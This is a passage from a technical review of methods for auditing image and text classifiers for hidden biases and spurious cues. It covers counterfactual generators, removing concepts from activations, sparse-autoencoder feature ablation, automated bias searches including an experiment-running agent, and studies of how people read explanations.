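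DeGrave and colleagues trained generators to change a picture until the classifier's prediction changed, whereas Goyal and colleagues changed a chosen concept and recorded the prediction. For each lesion, the generators produced one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Two dermatologists, working independently and blinded, then compared hundreds of these pairs for each classifier in random order and noted what differed.

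Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers. Dermatologists treat it as a warning sign, and four of the classifiers consistently did the same. The fifth, ModelDerm, was trained without magnified skin images and often used darker pigmentation in such images as a sign of a benign lesion.

The dermatologists also noticed many changes outside the lesion, including in the hair, texture and pinkness of the surrounding skin. DeGrave and colleagues checked one of these findings without a generator by using ordinary software to shift the colours of 20,260 real images. A pinker tint made one classifier, DeepDerm, more likely to predict "benign" and another, Scanoma, more likely to predict "malignant", consistent with the generated images. The researchers could not check most of the other findings this way because no existing tool could reliably add, for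 example, an atypical pigment network without changing anything else.

In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference, and it consistently went with the "malignant" version. This result has the clearest implications for fairness, because it could mean that the classifiers give more false alarms for patients with dark skin. It is also the hardest to interpret. The generators may not have separated skin tone from lighting, so the pictures cannot show which one the classifiers used. DeGrave and colleagues consider both possibilities worrying, because cameras often reproduce light skin more accurately than dark skin.

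#### A generator with seven controls

Rahman and colleagues, whose tests of TCAV are described above, built a generator that lets the auditor increase or decrease each of seven signs of melanoma. Increasing pigmentation raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on one dataset, by an average of 3.12, and in all six trained on another, by an average of 4.01.

However, the controls changed more than one sign at a time. The researchers used a separate model to measure the signs in the generated images. When they turned up the pigmentation control, this model's score for blue-whitish veil rose by 7.2 standard deviations, while its score for pigmentation rose by only 3.2. The increase in the melanoma logit could therefore have come from the veil.

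To separate the two, Rahman and colleagues used a regression to relate changes in the logit to changes in all seven signs and in colour. In that regression, the veil accounted for only 3–18% of the effect. But the measured changes explained at most 29% of the variation in the logits, so the classifiers may also have responded to changes that the researchers did not measure.

A faulty generator can also hide an effect. Turning up the control for blood vessels barely changed the melanoma logit in most of the first six classifiers. According to the regression, the change in the vessels raised the logit by 0.40 to 1.25, but the same control weakened other signs, which lowered the logit by 0.12 to 0.77. An auditor who looked only at the total change could have concluded that the classifiers ignored blood vessels.

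For a stricter test of whether the effect appears where it should not, the researchers used 18 classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses, including the one described earlier. Eleven of the 18 still responded more strongly to pigmentation than to the other signs tested. Relative to the normal spread of their logits, their average response was about a quarter of that of the classifiers trained on the real diagnoses. The size of the response is therefore better evidence than pigmentation ranking first.

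A standard significance test also marked 13% of the responses from these 18 classifiers as positive effects. The test treated each generated image as separate evidence, although all the images went through the same classifier. Repeated TCAV runs raise a similar problem.

### Removing a concept from the activations

Auditors can avoid generated pictures by changing the activations instead. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, describe a method by Anders and colleagues that removes a concept while the network is processing an image. Let $a$ be the image's activations, $v$ a CAV of length 1, and $m$ the average activations of images without the concept. The method replaces $a$ with:

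$$a' = a - \big(v \cdot (a - m)\big)\, v$$

The product $v \cdot (a - m)$ measures how far the image lies from the average concept-free image along the CAV. Subtracting this distance moves the image back to the average in that direction and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. The rest of the network then processes $a'$ as usual.

This is a larger change than the infinitely small step in TCAV, but it depends on the same vector. In the earlier kitchen example, the "female" CAV was (0.6, 0.8), where the second number stood for kitchens, and the apron logit was three times the kitchen activation. Take an image with activations (1, 1) and suppose that $m$ is (0, 0). The distance along the CAV is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so removing "female" gives:

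$$a' = (1, 1) - 1.4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, -0.12)$$

The apron logit falls from 3 to −0.36 entirely because the kitchen was removed, but an auditor might take the fall as proof that the network relies on gender.

#### Damage to ordinary images

Removing a direction can also harm predictions unrelated to the cue. Bareeva and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two classes of artificial birds. They added a green box to a third of the training images of the first class and labelled those images as the second class, so the networks learned to predict the second class whenever the box was present.

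Removing the direction for the box from a ResNet18 network raised accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% to 100%, but lowered accuracy on images without it from 98.8% to 40.1%. The direction also carried information that distinguished the second class of birds, and the published figures are what we would expect if the network now put every bird in the first class. The 100% therefore does not show that the network had learned to recognise birds with boxes properly.

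Bareeva and colleagues reduced the damage by removing the direction only when a separate detector found a box. Accuracy was then 97.0% with the box and 97.6% without it. The same method failed in two other types of network, where accuracy on images with the box fell from 27.3% to 3.0% in one and from 6.1% to 3.0% in the other. These networks clearly relied on the box, so a failed removal does not show that a network ignores the cue.

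#### Checking whether the removal worked

In *Reveal to Revise* (2023), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues proposed a cycle for correcting networks. The auditor finds a suspected cue, computes a CAV for it, corrects the network, and tests it on images with the cue added. If weaknesses remain, the auditor repeats the cycle.

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to medical classifiers with planted cues. After correction, they measured accuracy on clean images and on images where the cue appeared in every class. They also computed the cue's TCAV score. The table gives their results for ResNet50 networks with the conditional removal method.

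| Images and planted cue | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue in every class | TCAV score's distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, black microscope border | 87% | 60% | 0.07 |
| Digestive tract, timestamp | 97% | 92% | 0.11 |
| Chest X-rays, extra brightness | 81% | 76% | 0.30 |

The skin-lesion network had the TCAV score closest to neutral, but adding the cue reduced its accuracy by 27 percentage points. The chest X-ray network's score was much further from neutral, and its accuracy fell by only 5 points. Three networks are too few to establish a pattern, but the first row shows that a nearly neutral score after correction doesn't guarantee that the network has stopped relying on the cue. Auditors should therefore also test the corrected network on altered inputs.

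### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

A CAV requires the auditor to choose a concept and collect examples. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions, called features, from a network's activations without concept labels. It is a second network, which rewrites the activations of each input as a sum of features:

$$a = b + \sum_i f_i v_i + \text{error}$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training keeps most $f_i$ at zero for any one input. As a result, features often respond to a single recognisable thing, such as feminine words, whereas an ordinary activation may respond to several unrelated things.

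Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to remove gender from a classifier that guesses people's professions. They built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and took the texts from *Bias in Bios* (2019), a collection of short professional biographies with labels for profession and gender. Its creators had already tried deleting first names and words such as "she" and "Mr", and then examined which other words a classifier used as substitutes for gender.

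Marks and colleagues trained the classifier only on male professors and female nurses, an extreme case in which gender and profession predicted the label equally well. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

#### Worst-group accuracy

Overall accuracy can hide large differences between these groups, so the researchers also reported worst-group accuracy. For groups $g$:

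$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \frac{\text{correct answers in group } g}{\text{size of group } g}$$

A classifier that used only gender would correctly classify every male professor and female nurse and misclassify everyone else. Its overall accuracy would be 50% and its worst-group accuracy 0%.

#### The removal and its results

The researchers first identified 67 features that they estimated had the most influence on the classifier's answers. They then looked at the texts that activated each feature most and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Many of these responded to language associated with women or men. The researchers set the 55 features to zero and, in a further step, retrained the classifier on the original training data.

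The last two columns of the table follow from the paper's numbers but do not appear in it. Let $P$ be the share of answers that match the person's profession and $G$ the share that match what gender alone would predict. Because the four groups are the same size, the average accuracy is $P + G - 0.5$ for male professors and female nurses, and $P - G + 0.5$ for female professors and male nurses.

| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses |
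|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on all four groups | 93.0% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The original classifier relied mostly on gender. After the removal, the gap between the last two columns shrank from about 75 percentage points to 8, and then to 4 after retraining.

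The retraining result is especially informative because gender still predicted every label in the training data. The classifier could have gone back to using gender if enough information about it had remained easy to use, but worst-group accuracy rose from 76.0% to 89.0%.

The choice of features also mattered. Marks and colleagues removed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, identified using gender labels. Overall accuracy was the same as with the features chosen by hand, but worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%. When they removed 55 neurons chosen the same way, worst-group accuracy was 41.5%.

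#### Later and earlier attempts

Later work has improved the method and applied it to larger models. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a further 12.5% increase in worst-group accuracy on this task with sparse autoencoders specialised for the subject. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) choose features with a regression on recorded activations, which takes much less computation than estimating the effect of intervening on each one. They tested language models with up to 9 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as Pythia-70M, and found comparable accuracy with much less computation when they used the results to correct a classifier.

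Human judgement can also make a classifier worse. In experiments for *FIND* (2020), people looked at the words that activated each feature of a text classifier and switched off features that seemed irrelevant. This increased gender bias on two datasets of abusive comments. People had kept many features that responded to phrases that were both abusive and gendered, because they judged those features relevant. One annotator then switched off every feature that involved gendered words, on average 18 out of 30. This reduced bias on both datasets by most measures, although some of those features had also helped to detect abuse.

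### What a successful removal proves

If removing a set of features changes the predictions, the network was using something in those features. This is stronger evidence of what the network uses than being able to read gender from its activations. For the occupation classifier, removing the 55 features also shows that they caused most of the gap between the groups.

This result does not show that gender alone caused the gap. The researchers removed everything they considered irrelevant to profession, which could include features for hobbies or writing style that happened to differ between the male professors and the female nurses. Restoring the features one at a time, or in small groups, would show which ones bring the gap back.

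Some of the change could also come from general disruption, since almost any network behaves differently after losing enough features. The usual control is to remove the same number of random features that are about as active as the chosen ones. But general disruption would tend to lower accuracy for all groups, so it is unlikely to explain an increase from 24.4% to 76.0% in the worst group.

When removing a concept barely changes the prediction, the network may still rely on the concept through another route, as Dreyer and colleagues' melanoma classifier did with colour. Some information about the concept may also remain after the removal, as it did when Yeonsu Kim and colleagues removed sex from chest X-ray features.

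Changing the input can help answer both questions. For the occupation classifier, an auditor could take a male nurse's biography, replace "he" with "she" and the first name with a woman's, and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Suppose the original classifier switches from "professor" to "nurse", while the classifier with the features removed gives the same answer for both versions. Then the original relied on the changed words, and they affected its prediction through the removed features.

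## Searching for biases that nobody has named

TCAV tests only the concepts an auditor thinks of. In the planted-cue experiments, scores for ordinary concepts did not reveal an unsuspected hospital tag. Researchers have therefore developed methods that search for possible biases automatically. The best test of such a method is how often it finds a bias the experimenters already know about, and how often it reports one in a classifier that has none.

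### Early methods

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ACE. It cuts about 50 pictures of a class into segments of three sizes, from small patches of texture to whole objects. It then runs each segment through the network and groups segments with similar activations. Each group serves as the example images for one concept, which TCAV scores as usual.

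Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception V3. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They checked 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48. But nobody has a complete list of this network's biases, so the experiment cannot show how many ACE missed. ACE also discards segments that resemble few others, such as the grass around a single police van. This removes clutter, but it could also remove a cue that affects only a small share of images.

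Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, started from the model's mistakes instead. For each class, they trained a linear classifier to separate the images that the model got right from those it got wrong. The vector perpendicular to the boundary summarises the errors, much as a CAV summarises a concept. They used activations from CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space, so they could also look for captions that point in the direction of the errors.

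They tested this on a network trained to tell young faces from old ones. Most of the old faces in its training data belonged to men, and most of the young ones to women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors.

In another test, Jain and colleagues removed most examples of one subclass from each of 20 categories, such as beavers from "aquatic mammals". The caption naming the right subclass ranked first for 80% of the categories. However, there were only five captions to choose from, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time, and an auditor looking for an unknown bias has no such shortlist.

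### Splitting activations into parts

ACE puts each segment in a single group, even if it shows both a bird and water. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, avoided this with non-negative matrix factorization. They cut images into crops and put the activations into a table $A$, with one row per crop. The method then looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product is as close as possible to $A$:

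$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0, \quad W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Suppose a layer has three activations, and the method finds the concept vectors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3).

| Crop | Activations | Amount of concept 1 | Amount of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
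| C | (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| D | (0, 2, 6) | 0 | 2 |

The method receives only the activations and the number of concepts to look for. A person then looks at the crops with the largest amounts of each concept. If crop A shows a bird, crop D shows open water and crop C shows a bird on water, the concepts are probably "bird" and "water".

If negative numbers were allowed, the vectors (2, 2, 3) and (0, 1, 3) would fit the table equally well. The concepts would then be "bird on water" and "water", and crop A would be the first minus the second. Ruling out subtraction favours concepts that are recognisable parts of a picture.

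Fel and colleagues used this to explain why a network misclassified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, and they suggest that the network had learned these from pictures of people using shovels, for example to clear snow. The explanation is plausible, but there is no known answer to check it against.

### Tracking how an error would be corrected

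Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues combined this factorization with the classifier's errors in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (May 2026). They tested it on image collections with a known bias. Waterbirds contains pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and in the training data 95% of the birds have the background that matches their type, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, and in the version they used, blond hair was about as strongly associated with being a woman.

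For the class "waterbird", the method works as follows:

1. Take new images that the network classifies as waterbirds, cut them into patches, and split the activations into ten concepts.
2. Collect the errors. A false negative is a waterbird that the network calls a landbird, and a false positive is a landbird that it calls a waterbird.
3. For each error, change the activations in the direction that most improves the prediction, leaving the network's weights alone.
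4. Record which concepts this change adds or removes.

The change in step 3 is a single gradient step. If $a$ stands for the image's activations, $L$ for the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) and $d$ for the step size, the new activations are:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

A waterbird in a forest still has a waterbird's beak and feathers but lacks the water, so the correction should add "water". A landbird over the sea has the water but not the beak, so the correction should remove "water". Vitry and colleagues expect proper cues to change less. Let $I_k(a)$ be 1 if concept $k$ is present in the activations and 0 if it is absent. The bias score is:

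$$S_k = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\underset{\text{false negatives}}{\text{average}}\big[I_k(a') - I_k(a)\big] + \underset{\text{false positives}}{\text{average}}\big[I_k(a) - I_k(a')\big]\Big)$$

Suppose the correction raises the share of false negatives with "water" from 10% to 80% and lowers the share of false positives with it from 90% to 40%. The score is then (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. The researchers flag any concept that scores above 0.55.

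A legitimate cue can also score high. If the network misclassifies waterbirds whose beaks are hidden behind reeds and landbirds whose beaks look like a waterbird's, the correction will add "beak" to the waterbirds and remove it from the landbirds. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate a concept, but not proof of a bias.

The gradient may also contribute less than it seems to. Vitry and colleagues use the last layer before the logits, where each logit is a weighted sum of the activations. With two classes, the correction therefore moves every false negative in the same direction and every false positive in the opposite direction. Differences between images come mainly from the concepts they already contained. A useful comparison would be a simpler score that measures only how much more often a concept appears in false positives than in false negatives.

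#### Results on known biases

To check the flagged concepts, the researchers measured how strongly each one's presence correlated with the known cue, which was background for Waterbirds and gender for CelebA. They also suppressed the flagged concepts by subtracting them from the network's activations as it ran, and measured worst-group accuracy.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the known cue, flagged concepts | 0.389 | 0.163 |
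| Correlation for other pairs of concept and cue | 0.154 | 0.124 |
| Worst-group accuracy, original network | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Worst-group accuracy, flagged concepts suppressed | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy, random concepts suppressed | 43.7% | 45.4% |

The method clearly found the bias in Waterbirds, where the flagged concepts mostly showed vegetation or open water. Suppressing them raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 percentage points, while suppressing the same number of random concepts slightly lowered it.

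The evidence from CelebA is weaker. Suppressing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 10.4 points, but the results for random concepts varied so much (±17.9 points) that the gain may not be specific to the flagged ones. Almost all the flagged concepts had a statistically significant correlation with gender, but so did 77% of the other pairs.

Much of the bias also remained. Vitry and colleagues cite methods that use labels for the known cue and retrain the network. These methods reach 87–93% on Waterbirds and 81–89% on CelebA, although the Waterbirds figures come from a larger network.

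Their third test used handwritten digits, each digit paired with a different colour. The method never flagged grey for the digit 9 in ten runs with each kind of test data. It also flagged an average of 1.4 to 2.1 concepts in networks trained without a colour bias, so an auditor should expect some false leads. A threshold of 0.7 would have prevented them, but it would also miss more real biases.

#### Why gender was hard to recover

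No small patch of a face shows everything that distinguishes women from men in these pictures, whereas a small patch of sea is enough to show water. The method found separate concepts for hair, lips, eyes and foreheads, each of which carries some information about gender, but none had a correlation with gender above 0.4. Vitry and colleagues think that patches of a single size cannot easily capture an attribute spread across the face, and they suggest trying several sizes.

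They also think the unequal class sizes contributed. Blond men are rare in CelebA, with only 180 in the test images, compared with 9,767 women who are not blond. A method that learns from errors has few useful examples when the most informative group is so small.

Some of the flagged concepts are hard to interpret. One for the class "blond" shows long blond hair. The network could be responding to the length, which would make the concept a stand-in for gender, or to the colour, which defines the class. The patches show both, so looking at them cannot reveal which one the network uses.

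An association between women and aprons is more like the bias in CelebA than the one in Waterbirds. A patch-based search could easily return "long hair" or "bare arms", and the auditor would then have to work out that the underlying concept is gender.

### Agents that run their own experiments

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI agent to search for unnamed biases. The agent, a language model, can run the classifier, generate and edit pictures, and retrieve the real photographs with the highest scores. For a class such as "teddy bear", it lists possible cues, tests them on pictures and describes what raises the score.

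A second copy of the language model then describes ten pictures that should score high if the agent is right, and ten that should score low. An image generator makes the pictures, and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' scores don't differ enough, the agent revises its description and tries again. For "teddy bear", for example, the agent first said that the classifier favoured educational settings, but the new pictures showed that the scores depended more on whether a child was interacting with the bear.

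Li and colleagues built 130 artificial classifiers with 18 kinds of known dependence. Each combines an object detector with a second model that lowers the score if a particular cue is missing. One classifier recognises aprons best on women and another on men.

The main measure was how often the agent's description correctly predicted whether a new picture would score high or low. This accuracy rose as the agent revised its descriptions, and ended higher than that of three simpler methods. Another language model, GPT-4, judged which descriptions were closer to the truth. For classifiers with a strong dependence, it chose the revising agent's description in 59–62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

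Neither figure is the share of biases that the agent found. Li and colleagues give that share for ten additional classifiers with two cues each:

| How the cues work | Revising agent found both | Similar agent without revision found both |
|---|---|---|
| The score is high only if both are present | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| The score is high if either is present | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The researchers think the agent often stops once it has found one sufficient cue. This is a serious limitation for audits, because the agent could find a harmless bias and stop before it reaches a harmful one.

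The agent also did worse on reversed stereotypes, such as aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's expectations limit what it tests. The agent's instructions mention race, gender and age as possible biases, so the tests with gender do not show that it would have tested for gender bias without being prompted.

A ten-round search costs about $3, so auditing all 1,000 ImageNet classes would cost roughly $3,000. The agent needs only the classifier's scores, so outsiders could use it on some commercial services that they cannot audit with TCAV. *UNBOX* (2026) presents another method that uses only output probabilities. The method identified "water" as a cue for waterbirds and "branch" as a cue for landbirds, and a classifier retrained using these cues reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.6%.

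### Chance findings and fresh data

A search over many concepts will find some that look important by chance. Suppose an auditor measures the effects of 1,000 concepts that the classifier ignores, each with a standard error of 0.02. The largest measured effect will typically be about 0.065, more than three standard errors from zero. If the auditor measured that concept again on new images, the result would probably be close to zero.

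*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses this kind of check to search for biases in text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a small piece of code that can check any text. One pattern is that the second of two sentences contains a word like "never" or "not". The search produced 625 candidate patterns for judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and 1,695 for detecting toxic comments.

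Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172 patterns for the sentence task. To guard against chance findings, Ravuru and Srivastava split the data in two. They looked for patterns in one part, using a correction that limits the expected share of false findings, and kept only those that also passed in the other part. They selected the ten best for each task.

A classifier may ignore a pattern even if the pattern predicts the label in fresh data. To check, the researchers had a language model edit texts to remove each pattern without changing the correct label. For the sentence task, the edits confirmed that BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six.

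One pattern failed for both models, although it raised the odds of the label "contradiction" about tenfold. In the paper, removing it still lowered the predicted probability by an average of 7.4 percentage points, similar to the drop for some confirmed patterns. The pattern appeared in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to confirm a real effect.

For toxic comments, the patterns recovered six of the eight identity groups that the dataset's creators had labelled, including Muslims, Black people and LGBTQ people, but missed "male" and "female". A simpler search based on single-word statistics found none of the eight. UNMASK is therefore good at finding biases tied to particular words, but its creators acknowledge that it cannot find cues that are hard to express as a rule, such as writing style.

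Testing a finding on a different dataset is stricter than splitting one dataset in two, because the two halves share the same peculiarities. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that rank pictures by how well they match a text. It captions every picture, then compares how often each thing appears in the captions of the top-ranked pictures with how often it appears in all the captions. For example, one model ranked pictures of Asian women unusually high for the query "person". In a second collection of faces, 14 of 15 such findings went in the same direction as before. If the directions were random, at least 14 would match about once in 2,000 attempts.

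However, most of the effects were smaller in the second collection. One model's bias toward smiling faces fell from 12.3 to 6.0 percentage points, and another's bias toward shirts fell from 6.1 to 0.4. Some shrinkage is normal after a search, because chance often exaggerates the findings that stand out. An auditor should therefore report the effect size from the fresh data rather than the original estimate.

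Findings from generated pictures can also be checked against real photographs. Li and colleagues' agent reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms. With generated pictures, the average score was 0.22 in classrooms and 0.17 elsewhere. With real photographs, the gap was smaller, at 0.25 and 0.23. Another finding, that a pedestrian detector relies on crosswalks, became stronger with real photographs, which scored 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. But the real photographs being compared could differ in other ways too. People at crosswalks may be closer to the camera, for example, so editing the crosswalk out of the same photographs would be a better test.

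### Naming and judging a candidate

Someone still has to work out what a proposed concept represents. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe groups of image segments in one word. An average of 56% per group chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". An auditor who calls this concept "person" would collect different pictures for a follow-up test from one who calls it "face".

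Groups of errors can be harder to name. *VISCUIT* (Lee, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) describes a smile classifier that was right for only 40% of the images in one group, although the images had no obvious feature in common. To illustrate their visual tool, Lee and colleagues imagine an engineer who brightens the images, sees text and other patterns in the backgrounds, and concludes that the group shows smiling athletes in stadiums. They built the tool because automatic searches produce many such groups, some of which may not match any clear concept.

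Language models can suggest names, but they may describe a plausible cause instead of what affected the classifier. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to explanations from a separate model. It instead uses classifiers that first predict a set of named concepts and then base the class only on those predictions. This ties each explanation to the classifier's own calculation, but the method does not work for ordinary classifiers and can only attribute errors to concepts already on the list. *CB-SLICE* also ranks the groups of errors, because inspecting all of them takes too long and some are noise.

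Even an accurately named concept may be a legitimate reason to assign the class. One of the ten patterns that UNMASK labelled spurious for toxic comments was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing it had the largest effect, lowering BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 percentage points. But insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so a classifier that ignored them would be worse. The patterns for race and religion also had large effects, which is much more worrying because mentioning a group is not abusive in itself.

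*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) proposes a rule that could automate part of this judgement. Under the rule, a concept is spurious if the model relies on it but it rarely appears with the class in unbiased data. Jerseys would count as a proper cue for basketball in ImageNet, where almost every basketball photograph contains one, but might be spurious in a collection that included children playing in a park. Someone still has to decide which collection is unbiased, and that requires much the same judgement as deciding whether the classifier should rely on jerseys.

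## Whether people find biases with these explanations

An auditor who sees a high score for "female" in the class "apron" still has to decide whether the classifier is biased, how sure to be, and whether to keep looking. Researchers have tested how well people make these judgements, but mostly with online workers or students and with explanations other than TCAV scores.

### Confidence in wrong readings

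In their 2018 paper, Kim and colleagues tested whether people could read saliency maps correctly. They used two of their networks for captioned photographs, one trained on captions that were always right and the other on captions that were always random. Fifty workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each judged one network. In each of six tasks, a worker saw four photographs with their saliency maps, rated how much the picture and the caption mattered to the network, and said how confident they were.

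The workers correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so keeping only the confident answers would not have improved accuracy. For cabs, they saw no clear difference between picture and caption even in the network trained on random captions, which don't help it classify images.

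Kim and colleagues contrast this with TCAV, which correctly ranked the picture above the caption for cabs. But the workers never saw TCAV results, so the experiment shows that people misread saliency maps and doesn't test whether they would do better with TCAV. To compare the two, the researchers would have needed to show TCAV charts, some with misleading scores, to a second group of workers.

### A warning about spurious cues

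In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some of the classifiers were normal and others relied on a planted cue. The researchers showed participants one of three kinds of explanation, including TCAV results, or, as a control, only the classifier's predictions. They also warned some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious cues.

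| Median rating | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Defective, no warning | Defective, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the defective classifiers. With a warning, only the TCAV group did, giving them a median rating of 2, compared with 4 in the control group. This is the most direct evidence that TCAV can help people reject a biased classifier, but it applies only to people who already suspect a problem.

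The medians also allow a less favourable reading, in which some of the rejection may reflect general suspicion. A useful explanation should widen the gap between the ratings of normal and defective classifiers. With TCAV, the gap was one point whether or not participants had a warning, because the warning lowered both ratings. Warned participants with saliency maps also rated the normal classifiers one point higher. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle the question.

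A recommendation is also an indirect measure of whether someone found a bias. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A rating of 3 or 4 could therefore come from someone who missed the cue or from someone who noticed it and didn't mind.

### Concepts compared with a grid of pictures

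Sixt and colleagues asked people which attributes a classifier used. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in the position of their legs. When the legs were ambiguous, the animal's colour helped to predict the class. The shape of the animal's building blocks was also correlated with the class, while its posture and the background were not. The researchers changed one attribute at a time and confirmed that the classifier used colour. Changing the colour flipped 7.1% of its predictions, compared with 2.6% for the background, and only colour shifted the logit in a consistent direction.

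The study recruited 240 participants and kept 192 after excluding those who had misunderstood the task or copied and pasted their answers. Each participant saw one of three explanations:

- a simple grid of 50 pictures, sorted by the classifier's logit
- counterfactual images, which showed how an animal would have to change for the classifier to change its answer
- concepts that an algorithm had found by splitting up the activations, each illustrated by five pictures with highlighted regions

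They then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

| Explanation | Correct overall | Correct on colour | Correct on background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Grid of pictures | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

People shown the concepts scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so the concepts apparently misled them. Answering "relevant" every time would have scored 60%, because three of the five attributes were relevant. One participant complained that the highlighting always covered at least the whole animal, which made it impossible to tell whether the legs mattered. Saliency maps of faces have the same problem.

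This result applies more to the automated searches in the previous section than to TCAV, because a TCAV score is for a named concept, whereas these participants had to work out what each concept meant. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the logit (0.21 to 0.34), so even a participant who understood them perfectly could not have learned much from them.

Counterfactual images helped people find the colour bias, but their overall advantage over the grid was not statistically significant. They also caused a new error. The generator slightly altered the background along with the relevant attributes, and 12 participants took this as a sign that the background mattered.

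Many participants expected a relevant attribute to fit every picture. If they saw both blue and red animals of the same kind, they concluded that colour was irrelevant, and most people who reasoned this way missed the bias. An auditor checking for a gender stereotype could make the same mistake after seeing a classifier recognise aprons on several men. The classifier may still recognise aprons more reliably on women.

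### The number of concepts and how to display them

Auditors can compute scores for hundreds of concepts, but readers may not be able to use them all. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 125 online workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The workers saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked the ones present in the photograph. A program used their answers to score four possible scenes, and the workers then guessed which scene the classifier had chosen. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

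| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Longer lists took more time and led people to overlook more concepts, but hardly affected their guesses. The concepts also offered little advantage over example pictures.

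Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32 concepts, based largely on what people said they preferred. When offered explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers did not test anyone's performance with more than 32, so the study does not show that people's ability to use concepts fails beyond that number.

TCAV readers also have a different task, because they compare scores instead of looking for concepts in a photograph. They may still have many scores to compare, such as the 40 possible race scores for GoogLeNet's ping-pong ball class. A shorter list is easier to read, but whoever shortens it could leave out the one concept that would have exposed a bias.

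The way a report displays the numbers also affects whether people notice bias. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) studied 818 non-experts who read explanations of how each fact about an applicant, such as age, affected a model's decision to approve or reject a loan. Displays that people understood better made them more aware of bias and less trusting of the model.

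Making a model fairer increased trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing only the display, so that people noticed less of the same bias, increased it by 0.19. A company could therefore gain almost half as much trust by redesigning a chart as by reducing the bias, so an auditor should not treat readers' trust as a sign that an explanation works.

### When people accept an irrelevant cue

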